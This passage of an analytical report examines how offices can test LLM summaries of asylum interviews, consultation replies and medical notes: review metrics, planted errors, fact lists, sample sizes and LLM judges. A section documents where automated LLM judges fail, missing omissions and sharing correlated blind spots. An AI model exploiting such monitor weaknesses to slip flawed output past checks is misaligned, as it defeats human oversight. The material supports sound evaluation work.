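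Oversight can work when reviewers have other information and the authority to disagree. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect used an algorithm's risk scores, but they also had other information about the family and could reject a score. When a technical fault made some of the scores wrong, staff were less likely to follow those. The Scottish staff who checked Consult's labels, and changed many of them, had similar advantages.

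This reply is right, but accepting it means accepting much of Green's case. Nobody can know whether the conditions hold in a particular office without checking, and half of his proposal is to make agencies check. The disagreement is about what to do in the meantime. A defender of these tools would start using them and improve the review along the way, as the Home Office is doing. Green would keep the tool out until there was evidence. His approach seems better where an error can send somebody back to danger. But public approval before every adoption would be a heavy requirement for a tool that sorts consultation replies, where staff have time to compare the results with the originals.

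### Signs that a review is meaningful

An agency that wanted such evidence could collect four measures fairly easily, though each can mislead.

The software can log how often reviewers open the source, but not whether they read it. If caseworkers open the transcript in 8% of cases, they decide the other 92% from the summary and whatever else they remember. An officer who clicks the link behind each of the 12 sentences in the housing summary would be logged as checking every one, but would never see page 37. A low figure isn't necessarily a problem, since a doctor who treated the patient all week may not need to open the chart.

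Time spent is more informative when compared with the length of the document. At 250 words a minute, a 15,000-word transcript takes an hour to read, so if the log shows six minutes, the reviewer didn't read all of it. Scottish reviewers typically spent 23 seconds on an answer, which was enough because the answers were short. A long time in the log doesn't show that the reviewer read the document, because it may include breaks and other work. Averages can also hide rushed reviews. A caseworker who spends two hours on one file and two minutes on the next averages 61 minutes.

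The correction rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change, and it is probably the figure that agencies most like to quote. If ten summaries in 100 are wrong and reviewers change ten, the rate is 10% whether they fixed the wrong ones or rewrote ten good ones because they disliked the style. Biro's physicians edited more than half of the faulty drafts but corrected only about a third. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live trials clinicians nearly always had to edit AI drafts before sending them, and that the drafts were generally longer than the clinicians' own replies. Extra detail is one reason for the editing, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), but cutting detail is little evidence that a doctor would catch a missed blood clot. A falling rate is also ambiguous, because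 the tool may be improving or the reviewers may be giving up.

The detection rate for planted errors is the closest measure of whether reviewers notice errors. Estimating it precisely takes a fair number of planted errors. If a team catches 14 out of 20, its measured rate is 70%, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. The LLM checker in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* scored 0.939 on false statements that the researchers had constructed and 0.827 on ones that physicians had curated. Human reviewers may also do better on constructed errors. The false alarm rate matters too, because a reviewer could reach a 100% detection rate by sending back every summary.

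Omissions are as easy to plant as false statements. A manager can delete the sentence about the former partner with a key from a good summary and see which waiting list the officer chooses. But whoever plants the errors will be tempted to use false statements instead, such as a wrong date, because they are easy to think of.

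## What the cases show about testing a summary for faithfulness

Planted errors show how well reviewers check summaries. An office also needs to know how good the summaries are before review, and the earlier cases handled this in very different ways. The table compares seven of them and leaves out US agencies because none appears to have published a test of this kind.

| Case | What the model condensed or sorted | Who set the standard | Did the judges see its output first? | Could an omission count as a failure? | Did anyone measure decisions? | What could the affected person see? |
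|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scotland | Free-text answers, into themes | Government reviewers, one per answer | Yes, as ticked boxes | Yes, a missed theme | No, only the ranking of themes | The published analysis and some of the answers |
| ASIC trial | Five submissions | Five ASIC staff | Yes, unlabeled, with staff summaries | Yes, on the subjects in the instructions | No | Nobody was affected |
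| Canada's AI strategy | Public comments and expert reports | Department reviewers | Not published | Unclear | No | The summary, the raw answers and the reports |
| Asylum interviews | Transcripts | Home Office specialists | Yes, they graded finished summaries | Yes in the pilot, doubtful in 2026 | Partly, in the pilot | Nothing |
| Rickman's care notes | Social workers' notes | The same note with the gender changed | No human judges | Only if it differed by gender | No | Nobody was affected |
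| Discharge summaries, San Francisco | Notes on 100 hospital stays | Two hospital doctors | Yes, without knowing who wrote it | Yes | No, only possible harm | Nobody was affected |
| DWP letters | Incoming post, by type of vulnerability | Developers, mostly with invented letters | No | Yes, a missed letter | No | A public record, but no personal notice |

In four of the seven cases, people had the model's output in front of them when they judged it, which makes omissions harder to notice. The San Francisco doctors still found many omissions, because they searched the full notes for errors.

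Only the Home Office tried to assess decisions, and its specialists had already removed the bad summaries. According to the Home Office evaluation, assessors linked none of the failed decisions to the tool, but they were unlikely to find such a link without comparing the summaries with the transcripts.

The last column varies most. ASIC's trial affected nobody because the regulator didn't use the results in its work, according to the Australian news site Riotact (2024). The Scottish Government's consultation page, *Regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* (2024), lets anyone read the responses of those who agreed to publication, so an outsider could count some of the themes again. Asylum applicants can't see their summaries. Alsherif and Deen add that caseworkers have to read all the evidence but don't have to check a summary against the transcript.

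None of the seven combined a list of facts made in advance, a penalty for omissions and a measurement of decisions. An office could run a test with all three on closed cases.

### Listing the facts first

Before seeing a summary, two people who make these decisions for a living each read the whole file and list the facts that matter. They then compare lists and settle the differences. For each fact, they ask whether a colleague who didn't know it would be more likely to decide wrongly, and they grade it as decisive, important or background.

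Grading the importance of medical details requires written rules. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study from Composo, a company that runs automated checkers commercially, two LLMs graded the same details without rules and barely agreed beyond chance (a kappa of 0.18). With written rules, another pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set of details. A clinician outside the study later applied the same rules to 12 findings, matching the existing grade on nine and coming within one grade on the other three.

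Taking the list from a summary a colleague has already written saves time but can carry over the colleague's mistakes. A model shouldn't lose marks for including a fact the colleague forgot. The Composo study compared clinicians' notes on 98 consultations with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other, though the exact numbers are uncertain because LLMs seem to have done much of the comparison.

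An LLM can draft the list, provided it sees only the source record. The study's extraction step found 646 of 650 facts that people had listed for consultations the team wrote itself. Real transcripts are messier, and the model drafting the list may miss the same things as the model writing the summary, so a person still has to read the record.

### A summary with 96% support and 55% coverage

In an invented example, a woman claims asylum because she belonged to a banned political party. Two caseworkers find 40 facts in her interview that are relevant to the decision. The transcript supports 24 of the 25 statements in the tool's summary, so the support rate is 96%. The summary includes 22 of the 40 facts, so coverage is 55%. Some statements contain two of these facts, and others contain none.

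A manager who wants a single number could combine the two scores into an F1 score: 2 × 0.96 × 0.55 ÷ (0.96 + 0.55) = 0.70. Makinson and colleagues mention sources that call an F1 score above about 0.7 good, yet 18 facts are missing here. The manager also can't tell from 0.70 whether the problem is invention or omission, and because these need different remedies, the two scores should stay separate.

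A summary that covers 55% of the facts may be acceptable if the 18 it omits are background. One way to check is to give the decisive facts more weight. Suppose four of the 40 facts are decisive: her party membership, her arrest, a warrant still in force, and police visits to relatives in the city where she might otherwise move. Ten more are important and 26 are background. Two summaries, A and B, each cover 22 facts.

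| Grade | Weight | Facts in the file | Covered by A | Covered by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 10 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Important | 3 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Background | 1 | 26 | 12 | 9 |
| All facts | | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| Weighted coverage | | 96 points | 70 (73%) | 69 (72%) |

A and B get almost the same weighted score, although B leaves out the warrant. With weights of 5, 2 and 1, they tie at 67%. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, B scores higher, 66% to 62%. In a weighted average, enough lesser facts can always make up for a missing decisive one, and nobody can say what the right weights are.

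Failing any summary that omits or misstates a decisive fact works better than setting a threshold on average coverage. Weighted coverage can then rank the summaries that pass. The Composo study compared the two approaches using the same automated verdicts on medical notes. Notes with a planted omission averaged 92.9% coverage and sound notes 95.3%, because one missing fact among about 38 lowers the average only slightly. At a false alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on average coverage caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission. A rule that flagged any note missing a critical fact caught 20.6%.

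The rule depends on the grades, but some facts are decisive only in combination. A caseworker may believe an applicant because a dozen small details agree, though none would matter alone. The people making the list could mark such details as a group and require the summary to keep enough of them, or at least to report that the account was detailed and consistent.

The same rule should apply to false statements. If the one unsupported statement in the 25 gives the wrong month for a bus journey, it probably does little harm, but if it reports that the police withdrew the warrant, the summary should fail despite its 96% score.

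### Repeating the run and changing one detail

An LLM can write a different summary each time it reads the same file. Suppose the tool leaves out the warrant in one run out of five. A tester who runs it once has an 80% chance of missing the omission, and a tester who runs it five times still has a 33% chance (0.8⁵). It takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

Running the tool a few times on each of several dozen files would show whether it keeps failing on the same files or fails at random, so testers don't need 14 runs of every file. If the failures are random, staff could generate three summaries of each file and check the file for any fact that appears in only one or two. But if the tool always misses a fact that comes up late in an answer about something else, all three summaries will omit it, and the designers will have to change the instruction or the model.

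Repeated runs also provide the baseline that a paired test needs. Scoring both versions against one fact list shows which group gets the less faithful summaries, which Rickman's comparison of wording couldn't show. Women's summaries would be less faithful, for example, if they kept an average of 3.4 of the four decisive facts and men's kept 3.8.

The office should repeat the whole test when it changes the model or the instruction.

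### Deciding from the summary and from the file

Even a faithful summary might lead reviewers to a different decision than the full file would, and errors in a summary might not change the decision. To test the effect on decisions, an office can match reviewers by experience and give them closed cases. For each case, some reviewers get the full file and others get only the summary. They swap for the next case, so everyone works both ways but nobody sees the same case twice.

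At least two reviewers should decide each case from the full file, because people disagree even when they have read everything. Suppose two full-file readers disagree in 15% of cases, and a full-file reader and a summary reader disagree in 22%. The summary then accounts for about seven points. With only one full-file reader, the office would attribute all 22 points to the summary. The office should also check which way the extra disagreements go, since a summary that turns grants into refusals is worse than one that causes errors equally in both directions.

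A third group could get both the summary and the file, as caseworkers do in practice. If their decisions match those of people who read the full file, the summary probably does no harm under working conditions. If their decisions match those of people who read only the summary, the third group is probably not using the file.

This part of the test needs the most cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in an error rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each group needs about

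*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

decisions, where 7.84 comes from the usual 5% standard for statistical significance and the 80% chance. The immigration news service EIN quoted a report in which a sample of asylum decisions from May 2025 had a 42% rate of significant or fail errors. Starting from 42%, an office would need about 390 decisions per group to detect a rise to 52%, and about 1,550 to detect a rise to 47%. Neither group in the asylum pilot reached even 390.

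### How many summaries to check

Estimating how often summaries fail takes fewer cases. If the testers expect a failure rate of about *p* and want to know it within a margin of *m* either way, with 95% confidence, they need a random sample of

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*².

For an expected rate of 10% and a margin of three percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0009, or about 385 summaries.

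| Expected failure rate | Within 5 points | Within 3 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 203 | 457 |
| 10% | 139 | 385 | 865 |
| 20% | 246 | 683 | 1,537 |

The formula is unreliable when the sample contains only a few failures, as it would with 73 summaries and a 5% failure rate. The Wilson interval is more reliable for small counts. In the Composo study, an automated checker wrongly flagged one sound note out of 47, or 2.1%, and the Wilson interval ran from 0.4% to 11.1%.

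A random sample of 385 summaries gives little information about a small group. If 4% of applicants are children who arrived alone, the sample will include about 15 of their summaries. Even if none of the 15 fails, the true failure rate for children could be as high as 18%, by the same arithmetic as for DWP's 15 test letters per theme. Testers would have to check about 9,600 randomly chosen summaries to get 385 for children. Drawing a separate sample from the children's cases takes far less checking. If there are only 300 such cases, checking 169 of them gives the same three-point margin of error, because the sample then covers more than half of the group. Testers need about 200 summaries from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 20% for children and 10% for adults.

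These figures assume that the summaries are independent. If the 400 summaries in a sample come from 20 interviewers, 20 from each, the failures may cluster around interviewers who ask confusing questions. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between summaries from the same interviewer, the sample is equivalent to 400 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.05), or about 205, independent summaries.

A larger sample also can't correct a poor reference standard. The interval around Consult's average F1 score in Scotland was narrow, from 0.75 to 0.77, because the sample had thousands of answers. The interval reflects only random variation in which answers were sampled, so it doesn't account for any influence on reviewers from seeing the ticked boxes first.

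Reading 385 transcripts at the pilot's implied 72 minutes each would take one person about 460 hours, or 12 weeks. Having two people read every transcript would double the total hours. That is a lot of work, but it is small relative to the scale of a tool that processes thousands of interviews a month.

### Asking an LLM to be the judge

Offices will want to hand this reading to another LLM, and many researchers already do. The published agreement figures look encouraging. In the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), agreement between LLM judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. *AI Consilium* cites a study that found high agreement on clinical summaries.

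Like the share of messages sorted correctly, however, raw agreement can be misleadingly high, because a judge that passes everything can score well. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites an audit of 21 judge models in which raw agreement exceeded kappa, which corrects for chance, by 33 to 41 percentage points. Agreement also depends on which experts the judge is compared with. One judge in the healthcare review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

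LLM judges can also be good at one criterion and poor at another. *AI Consilium* describes a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria, and it recommends validating a judge on each criterion separately. Judges may also be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four LLM judges passed more answers than the stricter of two clinicians did, though the sample had only 50 items and the answers weren't summaries. *MedHELM* (2025), a benchmark for medical LLMs, has a validation design worth copying. At least two clinicians scored each answer in the validation subset, so the researchers could compare the LLM jury's agreement with clinicians against the clinicians' agreement with each other.

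#### Omissions

LLM judges seem weakest at detecting omissions, the criterion that matters most here. The Composo researchers built 500 pairs of medical notes. One note in each pair was sound, and the other had a single fact removed or a single detail added or altered. They then tried eight ways of asking an LLM to judge a note against the transcript. Counting ties as half, the judges scored the flawed note below the sound one 79% to 94% of the time when a detail had been added or altered. When a fact had been removed, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

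Telling the judge to look for missing information made it flag more notes, including sound ones. One version flagged 42% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the sound ones. Asking the judge eight times and combining the answers helped only a little. The researchers give the same explanation as for VeriFact, that an omission leaves no text to check.

The judges did better when an LLM first listed the facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and the judge then checked whether the note contained each one. On a held-out set of pairs, this version ranked the flawed note lower in about 79% of omission cases, against 53% to 65% for the best of the eight ordinary judges. It still missed most omissions when given one note at a time, as a judge in live use would be. Omissions were hardest to catch when a fact was removed from one part of the note but still mentioned in another, such as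 an examination finding that the conclusion still referred to. The best automated method caught only four of 57 such cases.

Other evidence on completeness is mixed. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether LLM judges could separate complete from incomplete answers by medical chatbots. The judges' area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was between 0.49 and 0.56 on one dataset and between 0.50 and 0.66 on another. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which tests software that writes reports on rare diseases, the LLM judge and clinicians agreed on omission scores in 26 of 30 assessments. With so few assessments, the true agreement rate could be from about 70% to 95%, and raw agreement on a scale has the weakness already described.

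These results suggest why the jury in Grolleau and colleagues' MedFactEval did about as well as a doctor. A doctor had approved the three essential facts beforehand, so each LLM only had to check whether the summary contained them. An office could divide the work the same way, with people listing the essential facts and LLMs checking whether the summary contains them. The Composo transcripts each covered a single consultation and yielded about 39 facts. A judge that has to find the important facts in a 50-page interview by itself may do worse.

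#### Shared blind spots

The usual remedy for an unreliable judge is a panel of several, which helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine LLMs from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to checking a claim against a source. Their answers were judged against the majority answer of 100 people.

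The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The formula for the clustered interviews applies to judges too:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The panel of nine models supplied about as much information as two independent judges. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one pair, on average. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so a panel checking plain facts should be more accurate, but its members could still make the same mistakes.

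It is unclear whether using models from different developers helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The disagreement may come from the tasks, since the first study used multiple-choice questions and the second used choices between two responses. Better models may not help either, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a different kind of automated judge tended to go wrong in the same places as LLMs.

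A model that judges a summary may rate a fact as unimportant for the same reason that the summarizer left it out. A list of facts written by a person protects against this because it doesn't come from a model.

#### Estimating a failure rate with a weak judge

A judge that misses most omissions can still help to estimate how common they are, if testers know its error rates. The best method in the Composo study flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of sound notes. Suppose an office runs it on 5,000 notes and it flags 12%. The share with an omission is then about

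(12 − 6.2) ÷ (36.9 − 6.2) = 19%.

The weak point in the estimate is the 6.2% error rate, which the researchers measured on 112 sound notes. The true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. At 3% the estimate rises to about 26%, and at 12% it falls to zero. The error rates also change with the material. On notes from commercial products, the same method gave a perfect score to only 56% of the notes in which reviewers had found nothing wrong, so the original cut-off no longer worked. An office would have to measure the judge's error rates on a few hundred of its own files that people had checked. Those files would already give it a direct estimate of the failure rate, so the judge would be useful mainly for noticing changes over time.

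### Totals and single cases

The same failure rate can be tolerable in one setting and unacceptable in another. Suppose 400 of 2,000 consultation responses mention parking, and a tool misses 40 of them and wrongly attaches the parking theme to 40 others. Despite these 80 errors, the table still shows 400, so the councillors who read it get the right count. Now suppose 400 of 2,000 asylum interviews mention a warrant, and the tool omits the warrant from 40 summaries and invents one in 40 others. The total is again correct, but the 40 people whose warrants were omitted may be refused asylum, and the errors in other people's summaries don't offset that harm.

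This is why Makinson and colleagues cared more about Consult's ranking of themes than about exact counts. Their argument is reasonable if the errors are spread fairly evenly, but Consult's were not entirely even. A test for a consultation should therefore check whether errors favor particular themes or groups of respondents. Having people label a few hundred answers from scratch, without seeing the tool's choices, would show this.

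For an asylum claim or a patient's chart, average accuracy can at most show whether the tool is fit to use, not whether a particular summary is bad. Each file needs its own protection, such as a reader who knows the case, an applicant who can correct the summary, or a caseworker who reads the whole transcript. DWP's letters need the same protection, because flagging the right number of letters overall doesn't help a claimant in danger whose own letter was missed.

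The tolerant standard suits only part of a consultation. Councillors who want to know how many people oppose a scheme need a total. But when one resident points out that the site floods, or an engineer finds that a US agency has left out half the hospitals, that point matters as much as a warrant does, and the summary has to include it individually. An office could use the tolerant standard for the counts and the strict one for such points. It would take a sample of responses, have people who know the subject list every point that could change the decision, and check whether each one reached the officials' summary.
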